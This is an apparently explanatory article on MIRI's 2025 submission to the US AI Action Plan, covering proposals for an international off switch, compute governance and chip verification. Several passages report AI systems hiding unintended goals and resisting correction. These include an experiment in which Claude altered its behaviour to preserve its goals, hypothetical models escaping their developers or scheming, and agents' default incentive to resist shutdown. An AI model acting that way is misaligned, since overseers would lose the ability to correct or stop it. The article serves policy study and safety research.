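# The MIRI Technical Governance Team's 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan

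## What did the White House ask for, and who answered?

In early 2025 the US government invited the public to help it write a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, responded with a submission dated 14 March 2025. The team is a small group that studies how governments could restrict dangerous AI development. MIRI's staff are most concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. They expect that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. They put that view to an administration that had just made American dominance in AI its official aim. The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025.

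### The order and the request

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had set federal policy. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance", for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human well-being. It gave Trump's science adviser, his special advisor for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days, until 22 July, to deliver an action plan for that policy. The same three officials also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that obstructed the new policy.

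The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then sought ideas through a request for information (RFI), a notice with which a US agency invites public comment before it writes a policy. The notice appeared on 6 February as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could answer, including companies, academics, state and tribal governments, and private citizens. OSTP wanted actions that would strengthen American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off the private sector. The list of about twenty suggested topics included risks, regulation and governance, international collaboration and export controls, so MIRI's subject fell within the request, although its aim of stopping the most advanced AI work altogether was not an obvious fit with OSTP's goals.

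Respondents had a little over five weeks, until 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 15 March, to submit no more than 15 pages in 12-point type. They also had to state that the government could reuse their text without attribution, which makes it hard to trace a comment's influence on the plan.

Five days after the notice appeared, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* presents that remark alongside the call for comments.

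The comments were published on 24 April. NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates research on computing and networks, counted 10,068 after removing duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. In the White House announcement, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025), OSTP director Michael Kratsios took the volume as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. The announcement's examples of topics include chip manufacturing, workforce training and scientific research, but not risk. NITRD also promised to consider the comments when it updated the government's strategic plan for AI research.

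### MIRI and its turn to policy

MIRI is more than twenty years old and spent most of that time on alignment, the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI that does not cause a catastrophe. It changed course in 2024 because alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone too slowly, and MIRI now thought it extremely unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI still does some of that research, but it now works mainly to persuade policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI.

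Lisa Thiergart founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024. According to MIRI, its researchers include Aaron Scher, who works on international coordination and verification (how parties to an agreement can confirm that the others are keeping it); Peter Barnett, a physicist by training who studies what tests of AI systems can and cannot establish; and David Abecassis, who designed video games before turning to competition between the United States and China. In April 2024, the team answered an earlier federal request, writing to the Office of Management and Budget about how agencies buy AI. That response referred to "catastrophic and societal-scale risks" (MIRI, 2024). Eleven months later, the team submitted MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. Its summary of the new submission uses stronger wording, starting from the view that AI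 poses existential risks to humanity, meaning risks to its survival.

This plainness was deliberate. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) worldwide. Policymakers build coalitions by compromising, and MIRI fears that compromise would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless. It thinks that only officials who really understood that misaligned superhuman systems would kill everyone, including their own children, would pass strong enough laws and enforce them.

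Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it declined for three reasons. Plenty of other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and by MIRI's account, many of their staff agree with it in private but soften the message in public. Audiences know when someone is manipulating them. And a demand this large needs the whole argument behind it. MIRI accepted that officials might take it less seriously or stop inviting it, at least in the short term. It wants superintelligence to be built once people know how to do so safely, and believes that never building it would be tragic.

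Alongside the shutdown, MIRI makes what it calls a less dramatic request, for an off switch. This is the set of technical, legal and institutional means by which governments could carry out a halt on demand. A halt is an internationally agreed stop to the development and deployment of frontier AI until the work can safely resume. MIRI's definition of the off switch mentions international controls on compute and a streamlined procedure for using them. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. One can therefore ask governments to prepare the off switch now and decide later whether to halt.

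Readers of the strategy disputed the confidence behind it. One put the chance of human extinction from AI this century, without a global pause, at under 20 per cent, and attributed estimates above 80 per cent to several people at MIRI. The same reader complained that MIRI's case rests on analogies and makes almost no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another reader answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can say something about the climate in 2100 but nothing about the weather two months from now. Someone replied that people who forecast the climate of 2100 normally have forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too.

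That last reply seems right about evidence, and since MIRI is so confident in its theory, it ought to make some predictions that can be checked before the outcome is known. This matters less to the case for an off switch, because a government that put the danger well below 20 per cent would still have reason to want a way to stop AI development. MIRI also argued in its submission that its recommendations would improve American AI governance whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

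### What the other respondents wanted

The submissions differ most on loss of control, the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and people can no longer correct or stop it. The three large developers that published their comments said little or nothing about this risk.

For OpenAI, Lehane (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, with protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. He also asked for wider exports of American AI to friendly countries, freedom to train on copyrighted work, and government backing for data centres and power lines. The dangers he describes come from people and states. They include cyberattacks, weapons and espionage, but the main one is China taking the lead. He uses the term "AI safety" only once, in the name of a federal institute. *AI Action Plan Responses*, a Center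 for AI Safety newsletter on the three companies, slightly overstates this by saying that OpenAI avoided the term altogether, probably to suit the administration.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's … Request for Information* (2025) contains a similar list: more energy, lighter export controls, access to training data, and a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Google also complained that policymakers had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks". It summarised its three main areas as investment, government adoption of AI, and pro-innovation policy abroad.

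Anthropic (2025) took the dangers of the coming technology more seriously. It expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as early as late 2026 or 2027. It asked the government to build its own capacity to test models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips, and help protect the laboratories against theft. It wrote that if the evidence showed critical risks, the law should require developers to test for them. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It addressed control over AI systems themselves in only one item near the end of a list, which proposed a study of the security that "highly agentic models" might need. Such control was not one of the six areas into which Anthropic grouped its requests.

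The safety organisations' submissions varied more than one might expect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister body of the newsletter's publisher, focused on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* lists mandatory technology for verifying where advanced chips are, better intelligence on foreign AI projects, and offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from the riskiest ones. These measures are aimed at rogue actors and rival states, and would slow some dangerous projects abroad. The submission does not propose a domestic moratorium.

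METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, did treat loss of control as central. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) asks officials to plan around the likelihood that AI systems will acquire unintended goals, conceal them and resist their removal. Unlike MIRI's communications strategy, it leans on measurements:

- The length of task that AI systems could complete, counted in the time a human expert needs, had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, to over 30 minutes.
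- On a set of AI research problems, the systems matched the 37th percentile of human experts.
- In an experiment by Redwood Research and Anthropic, the model Claude, on being told that training would change its goals, strategically altered its behaviour to keep them.

This is the kind of checkable evidence that MIRI's critic had found missing, though it supports a premise of the extinction argument (that capable systems may resist correction) and not the conclusion. METR's requests were correspondingly moderate and did not include a moratorium. It asked for better security at the laboratories, formal standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, and a measure of how far companies had automated their own research. It also wanted the government to prepare interventions, such as compulsory reporting and outside oversight of very large projects, in case they were needed.

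The Future of Life Institute responded with *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), which called for a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control, including those that can improve or copy themselves. Van Beek had spent twenty years as an adviser to the Republican senator John Thune, and the recommendations reflect that background. He places the moratorium under the heading of protecting the presidency, and he recommends that the White House Faith Office help lead a religious advisory council on AI.

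ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, went at least as far. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposes an independent regulator that would license any training run above 10^25 computing operations. The regulator would also enforce bans on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and a board attached to it could order dangerous models shut down. An international deal, possibly including China, would follow. The proposed ban has no stated end, so "moratorium" is if anything too weak a word for it. ControlAI was also no more diplomatic than MIRI, telling the White House that if companies went ahead "we will all be dead". In 2024, MIRI had justified its own bluntness partly by a lack of candid voices in the debate, a gap that ControlAI was helping to fill by March 2025.

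Van Beek also asked the government to mandate an "off-switch", but his differs from MIRI's. He wanted a device on each advanced AI system that would stop the system automatically when its behaviour became dangerous. Only a human could then turn the system on again. For the most capable systems he wanted a dead-man's switch, which trips unless someone keeps holding it open. MIRI's off switch would apply to the whole industry through governments' control of compute, and would not depend on anyone catching a particular system misbehaving.

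The difference matters in practice because a device on a single system must work against the system it is meant to restrain. MIRI's researchers had met this problem earlier, when they worked on alignment. In a paper on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, they looked for a design that would shut down at the press of a button without first trying to prevent the press. According to MIRI's description of that work, a rational agent has incentives to resist by default.

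Under export controls, Van Beek's submission proposes something nearer to MIRI's idea. Large clusters of chips running the most sensitive models would have to renew a licence regularly through signals from authorised servers, and would stop working if the check failed or if they left an approved area. Van Beek wanted this to keep American models from adversaries. In principle, a government with such chips in place could also withhold the renewals at home.

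## What did MIRI recommend, and why?

MIRI published two short summaries of its submission. One lists more government capacity, continued US technological leadership, coordination with China on AI governance, and restrictions on the proliferation of dangerous AI, meaning its spread to people or states likely to do harm with it. The other repeats the calls for state capacity and international coordination, and adds research into verification and export controls, which limit the sale of AI chips and related technology abroad. Apart from a sentence about existential risk, the summaries could have come from an ordinary Washington think tank. Neither includes a task or deadline for any agency, and neither mentions a halt or an off switch. Because the summaries are so short, the absence of the word "halt" is only weak evidence about the submission itself.

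The Technical Governance Team was using both terms freely by 1 May, seven weeks after the submission, when Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the team's reasoning at length in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, along with about 400 research questions. Their main request was that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They wrote for the team, not for MIRI as a whole. Their agenda is the best guide to why the team wanted these measures, but it came later, so it cannot show what the team told the White House in March.

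### The argument for an option to stop

Barnett and Scher's argument begins with their expectation that AI would surpass the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. They based this on the stated aims of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on other people's forecasts that the companies would succeed within a few years. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, progress might speed up sharply in a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. In spring 2025 many experts thought these forecasts too early, but they look better now. MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), includes an item on an OpenAI model's solution to a very well-known open problem in mathematics.

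Researchers cannot properly inspect the goals that a frontier model picks up in training, and Barnett and Scher think that nobody knows how to do so even in principle. Solving the problem could take decades. They therefore regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They cite earlier papers for this instead of arguing for it in detail. It needed more argument here, because critics of MIRI dispute this premise more than any other. However, the case for having an option to stop requires only the much weaker claim that nobody can yet show that control would hold. The experiment by Redwood Research and Anthropic, in which Claude changed its behaviour to protect its goals, is enough to support that claim.

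A government that rejects a halt today might want one later. Barnett and Scher discuss "warning shots", events that could change officials' minds, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers and trying to gain power, or a company catching its model scheming. They do not count on such events, because the same evidence convinces some people but not others, and a warning shot is only useful if humanity survives it. They also acknowledge that a false alarm could be harmful and that a halt that came too late would be useless.

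Governments have sometimes agreed to give up a harmful technology. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and use of biological weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The team does not rely heavily on these precedents, because banned technologies usually offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely valuable to both armies and businesses right up to the point where development has to stop.

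Barnett and Scher say only that if world leaders decided on an off switch tomorrow, building it would probably take "months or more". They leave open which parts need an early start and which could wait. Their better argument for haste is that the opportunity may disappear. Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of specialised chips. Large numbers of chips are easy to detect, and the supply chain runs through a few companies, so governments can control them. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability, and other countries may learn to make their own chips. Once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. In June 2026 the team published a paper on this problem, *The Closing Window*, which MIRI describes as an analysis of how governments could lose the ability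 to slow or stop AI even if they wanted to.

The team concludes that governments should start building the off switch for AI development now, without waiting for officials to agree about the risks. In its blog post announcing the agenda, MIRI wrote that humanity's ability to stop AI development in a coordinated way "should be uncontroversial".

This is the logic of insurance, which is worth buying if the premium is small compared with the loss it covers multiplied by the chance of that loss. People who disagree widely about the chance can still buy the same policy if they agree that the premium is modest. It is doubtful that the burden of a worldwide off switch would be modest. Barnett and Scher themselves warn that a halt may take more monitoring than earlier treaties did, because data centres that could train a dangerous system also do a great deal of harmless work.

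The idea has gained at least one important supporter, Anthropic. The company did not include it among its main requests to the White House in 2025, but in June 2026 it wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". MIRI quoted the statement and urged its readers to ask their representatives to support an international halt, though Anthropic had endorsed only having the option.

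### Are the measures worth having anyway?

MIRI's claim that its recommendations make sense at any level of extinction risk has some outside support. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, sent the White House its own list of recommendations. IFP also wanted the government to enforce export controls better and build state capacity, meaning the staff, expertise and information it needs to understand AI and act on it. Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a widely read blog on AI, liked much of the list but complained in *More on Various AI Action Plans* that it ignored every catastrophic risk except authoritarianism. So it was possible to argue for at least two of MIRI's measures without mentioning extinction. But Mowshowitz suspected that IFP had existential risk in mind and included proposals that would help with it without saying so. If he is right, the overlap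 is weaker support for MIRI's claim.

IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) analyses a larger sample of 4,784 recommendations, which IFP used AI to extract from organisations' 721 submissions. Several of MIRI's measures closely resemble recommendations in that sample.

Even an official who finds talk of extinction absurd has good reason to want more state capacity, because the government still needs to know whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. IFP counted 605 recommendations about gathering evidence of AI's risks, including calls for a well-funded federal centre that would test models. MIRI's own team is fairly sceptical of what testing can prove. According to MIRI, the team argued in a December 2024 paper that tests can show the minimum a system can do, but that nobody should rely on them alone to establish that it is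 safe.

Research into verification also passes, mostly because it costs little compared with what it might make possible. An official with no fear of extinction could still want an agreement on military uses of AI, and would need to know whether the other side was keeping it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, includes verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other, as well as diplomacy to keep international cooperation possible. "Low-regret" means roughly what MIRI claims for its own list, that the steps would be sensible in many different futures.

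Talking to China has few downsides, but its value depends on whether the two countries have something to agree on. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology will see little need for talks, but those who worry about terrorists using AI, or about a clash between two militaries that both rely on AI, have a reason to talk that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

People's views on export controls depend mostly on how they see China. IFP found 194 recommendations about these controls, and most were for making them stronger or more effective. Some were for giving more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, or for chips that could report their own location. Many others were for reducing the burden on American companies. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely but sees China as a military threat will probably support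 tight controls, while someone who worries about neither will mainly be concerned about lost sales.

Limits on proliferation would be the hardest recommendation to defend to a sceptic, because they can mean stopping companies from publishing their models' weights. IFP counted 156 recommendations on open-source AI, including both requests for public money to develop such models and warnings about their risks. MIRI's summary refers only to "dangerous" AI, which makes the recommendation look less controversial than it is. Almost everyone would restrict a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but people disagree about which models could do that and how sure one has to be before restricting them.

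The administration was already committed to AI dominance, so it needed no persuading on the remaining measure, US technological leadership. But people who share MIRI's fears might well object to it. Their objection would matter because a measure that is good "regardless" of one's estimate of the risk should also be good when that estimate is high.

### Four futures

The four scenarios Barnett and Scher compare help explain why the team wants a lead. In the one they favour, governments build an off switch and eventually use it to halt frontier AI, possibly for decades.

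In the second scenario, a US national project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described futures like this. The team thinks the resulting system would only "miraculously" do what its makers intended.

The light-touch scenario resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little government interference. The team doubts that this can last, because it expects governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armed forces. It also doubts that defensive technology will keep up, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

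In the last scenario, the great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a similar approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* earlier in 2025. For the threats to work, the projects' security has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in rival states, which is a strange goal.

The team rated each scenario on four dangers. One was "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

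| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgements, and they follow mainly from how the team describes each scenario. In its description of the halt, the world cooperates. A halt that China ignored, or that the United States abandoned after an election, would hardly score "low" for war and loss of control, so the ratings reflect the value of a successful halt more than the wisdom of attempting one. The team acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy", because it leaves open how development would resume. Barnett and Scher suggest that it might resume through a single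 international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

In November 2025, eight months after the submission, the team made its proposal more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep the AI applications that are already safe.

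### The lead and the race

If the United States tries to stay ahead, China has a reason to speed up, and American companies gain an argument against ever slowing down. The team can't easily dismiss this objection, because it says that racing makes all the outcomes it fears more likely.

Barnett and Scher reply that if American developers are well ahead, the United States could stop first, on its own, and use the time to negotiate and to develop ways of verifying an agreement. Stopping first would be expensive, which would help convince other governments that the United States was serious. If the American lead were small or nonexistent, China would have to stop at the same time, which would be much harder to arrange. Either way, a halt in one country could not last, because others would catch up.

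The Noahpinion list similarly argues that a longer lead over China gives the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

This works only if the leading country is willing to use up its lead, and it could easily use it for something else. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of advanced AI, describes one alternative called "burn the lead". In this plan, the United States gets at least a year ahead and builds the most capable systems it can still control. It then uses them for alignment research while it sabotages projects that refuse to cooperate, such as Chinese ones. The United States would thus use its lead for more AI development and for a conflict that the MIRI team wants to avoid.

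How a country stays ahead also matters. It can speed up its own AI development with subsidies and new data centres, or slow its rivals by denying them chips and preventing them from stealing models. Barnett and Scher mention both kinds of measure, admit that some would speed up AI development, and ask which would not. Slowing rivals seems compatible with a later halt, but speeding up does not, or at least the team would need to explain why the time gained over rivals is worth more than the time lost by getting closer to superintelligence. The team also lists how to measure the American lead as one of its most important open questions, so a president might not know how much time the lead provided.

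### Export controls and China

After spending years trying to deny China advanced chips, the US may find it hard to persuade Beijing that a proposed halt isn't another attempt to keep China behind. Export controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and outsiders would find those chips harder to count.

Barnett and Scher's discussion of compute suggests a reply. Any halt would depend on knowing where the chips are, and smuggled or unrecorded chips would undermine it whoever held them. Controls that keep the supply chain concentrated and the chips in known places would thus preserve the ability to locate chips, which both sides would later need. Barnett and Scher expect that countries would need incentives as well as pressure to join an agreement, and they suggest sharing the benefits of AI. They also want a treaty to impose the same duties on every party, unlike export controls.

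The reply is reasonable about the chips but does less to answer the worry about trust. It is also weakened by the team's own worry, described by Barnett and Scher, that if other countries make their own chips, it could end the opportunity to govern AI through the present supply chain. They treat it as an open question whether the United States can keep China from getting enough compute for dangerous models. Two weeks after publishing the agenda, the team sent the government another comment, on the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips. The comment proposed specific changes to the rule and discussed how export controls affect the risks from AI.

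Export controls could be more useful in diplomacy if the government were willing to relax them for something in return. Some respondents in IFP's analysis proposed a version of this, with easier exports for buyers who accepted stricter security. The US could in principle offer China chips in exchange for verification, but it would then be selling hardware to the rival the controls were meant to restrain.

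### Abuse of the power to halt

Whoever can shut down AI projects everywhere can also shut down a competitor's project and keep their own. Barnett and Scher accept that an off switch "would pose some risk of being abused for authoritarian ends", and elsewhere call central control of compute a major risk for such abuse. In their table, they rate the halt "mid" for bad lock-in, no better than the light-touch world.

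The MIRI team thinks every safe route to superintelligence requires some kind of coordinated control, and that the worst kind would be a victorious national project's control over everybody else. In its view, an off switch that many countries enforce together, under a treaty that binds them all equally, would be harder for any one government to capture. The team also favours monitoring that reveals as little as possible about what people do with their chips.

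The comparison with a national project is convincing, but the one with the light-touth world is less so because it depends on the premise about control, which the agenda mostly leaves to other papers. Someone who thinks the danger from superintelligence is low could reasonably prefer many competing companies to any central authority, even a multilateral one.

The reply also applies much better to the finished off switch than to its early stages. Barnett and Scher ask what the smallest workable version would look like, and give the example of an off switch that covers only the United States. That version would have no foreign partners to restrain its owner. They also ask whether a president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it, and which agencies should be in charge. In September 2025 the team published a paper on the lawsuits that AI regulation could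 provoke under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law, which MIRI presents as a study of litigation risks. Those lawsuits are an obstacle to anyone trying to bring about a halt, but they might be the only protection available to a company that a president had singled out unfairly.

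## How would an off switch for AI development work?

MIRI's summaries of the submission mention only research into verification and export controls as technical means for a halt. The team's other papers add chip tracking, monitoring of chip use and caps on the size of training runs. The team surveyed ways to verify AI agreements in November 2024, four months before it wrote to the White House, but its first full design was the draft agreement of November 2025. In that design, the off switch is mostly a set of standing controls. Governments find the chips, keep them in known places, monitor their use, and have the legal power to stop them.

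### Why start with the chips?

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but chips are easier to count, partly because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the specialised memory. China is building its own supply chain, but for now inspectors at a few factories could count most new AI chips as they were made.

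Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip they use as a unit of measurement) would be very hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Control over chips also limits the training of AI models much more effectively than their use. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that acts before anyone trains a dangerous model can therefore concentrate on large data centres, but if it acts later, it has to watch small ones as well.

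### Finding the chips and keeping track of them

The draft agreement would give each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Officials would search using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and tips from insiders. They would keep a register of the chips, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, though some people with small clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely.

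Chips that reliably reported their location would make some of this unnecessary. To locate a chip, a trusted server sends it a challenge, the chip signs the challenge with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. The true distance is usually well below that, because signals in optical fibre are slower and the chip needs time to respond.

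A chip that responded to a server in Singapore this quickly could not be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A slow response proves little about a chip's location, since a nearby chip can also respond slowly.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper for MIRI, Rahman considers such checks a strong measure, but current chips lack them and many could not be upgraded. Scher and colleagues thought on-chip controls able to withstand a hostile state would take another two to five years to develop. They saw no good alternative until then to gathering the chips in places inspectors can visit.

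### How large a training run?

The draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 computing operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and developers could do smaller runs freely. The team would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

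The size of the largest unmonitored cluster fits these limits. An H100 can perform at most 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at the low precision that suits AI, and developers do well to get half of that in practice. Sixteen of them therefore manage

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

At that rate, reaching 10^24 operations would take about 63 million seconds, or two years, and reaching 10^22 would take just over a week. Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore do a small run in secret, but a banned one would take about two years. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in under three hours, so occasional visits by inspectors would not be enough to monitor it.

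### Watching what the chips do

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things that countries might want to check about each other's AI, including safety tests and the uses of finished models. Verifying a halt is a narrower task that mainly requires proof that the declared chips are not training a prohibited model.

The crudest method is to turn the chips off. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that inspectors can confirm this from a data centre's power use and cooling. But while the chips are off, nobody can use them for harmless work either. The draft agreement keeps this method as a fallback for facilities where inspectors cannot tell what is going on.

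To keep existing AI services running, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so connecting them with slow cables would permit inference but make large-scale training impractical. MIRI published a study of this approach in July 2026. Inspectors could also look for signs of training in the chips' power use, heat and network traffic. If a training run needed approval, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

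### Checking a rival's data centre

Neither country would trust monitoring equipment that the other had built, and neither would let the other read its companies' secrets. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way round both problems for MIRI:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the data that enters and leaves a group of chips.
2. They send the rival country only a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The hash does not reveal the data, but the owner cannot later substitute different data without changing it.
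3. The rival picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility on the site.
4. Computers in that facility rerun the work to see whether it gives the recorded result. Each country supplies its own computers, and they check each other's answers.

Random checks can deter a state from cheating because it would have to avoid detection every time. Suppose a secret project involved 1,000 separate jobs and the rival rechecked one job in a hundred. The chance that none of the jobs was rechecked would be 0.99^1000, about 1 in 23,000.

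This assumes that a recheck always recognises a bad job and that the rival believes the result. Readers who commented on Cankaya's draft doubted both. They argued that if the inspection software often raised false alarms, the rival would learn to ignore them, and actual cheating could be dismissed as another false alarm. Cankaya accepts that treating every technical fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, and wants the two countries to agree beforehand on how they would investigate. The paper leaves that procedure for later, although the deterrent depends on it.

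The team has removed one source of false alarms. Rounding on AI chips can give the same job slightly different results, so a cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can reproduce the rounding exactly, so a recheck of inference either passes or fails. Training is harder to recheck because each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya would start with inference and audit finished models until methods for training are ready. That order suits a strict halt fairly well, since a data centre that can account for all its work as inference has little capacity left for training.

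None of this would detect an undeclared data centre. Cankaya does not address that problem, and neither does *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a related design from researchers at other organisations. Monitoring therefore depends on earlier chip tracking to locate such sites.

Researchers are cautiously optimistic about how soon this could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that Scher co-wrote, concluded that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that countries could install in weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, but so far it is only a design. Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring methods still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by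 states.

### Who could order a stop?

Under the draft agreement, the ban on large training runs would apply from the start, so halting them would not require a separate order. A technical body would run the system under a council whose first two members would be the United States and China. The technical body could pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits at once, but only for thirty days unless the council agreed to keep the change. The draft also lists remote controls that would let the council disable chips if it could not verify what they were doing.

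Each council member has a veto, which stops one side from loosening the limits by itself but complicates surprise inspections. The draft allows up to 20 of these a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the council has to approve each one by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. This is an odd gap in an agreement between rivals, although a refusal would look suspicious and both countries would keep using their satellites and spies.

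Each government would also need matching powers at home. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it compensates the owner. For dangerous research, they cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional.

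### What other plans would need

The draft agreement is only one way to organise a halt. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, compared five plans that involve stopping some AI work. They devised two of the plans themselves. The other three are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues.

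| Plan | Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute wake-up | Halt AI after it has done serious harm | Emergency shutdown, then worldwide compute monitoring, a ban on some research, and limits on releasing models |
| Chip production moratorium | Stop the supply of new AI chips | Checks that factories have stopped making them; control of existing chips would help |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prevent superintelligence for twenty years | Licences based on compute, and bans on abilities such as self-improvement |
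| *Keep the Future Human* | Prevent autonomous general AI that is smarter than people | Compute limits built into hardware, and stricter legal liability |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deter rivals from destabilising projects | Threats of sabotage, export controls, and protection of models and algorithms from theft |

All five plans need substantial control over compute, and most also need to keep dangerous models from spreading. The moratorium is the least technically demanding, because rivals can tell from satellite images and electricity use whether a chip factory is idle. But it only works if dangerous AI needs more chips than the world already has, which becomes less likely every year. The wake-up plan requires the least political action beforehand, but it may be the hardest to carry out technically because dangerous models could be widespread by then.

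Barnett and colleagues also graded 35 measures. They found no technical obstacle to 15, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Another 12 needed significant work, and 8, including on-chip location checks, had no working prototype. It seems governments could already carry out a crude halt, with inspectors on site and many chips switched off. Much of the missing technology would make a halt cheaper and less intrusive.

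### Better algorithms

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five involve someone building or releasing a dangerous model. The other two are steady progress in algorithms and the arrival of new methods that need far less compute.

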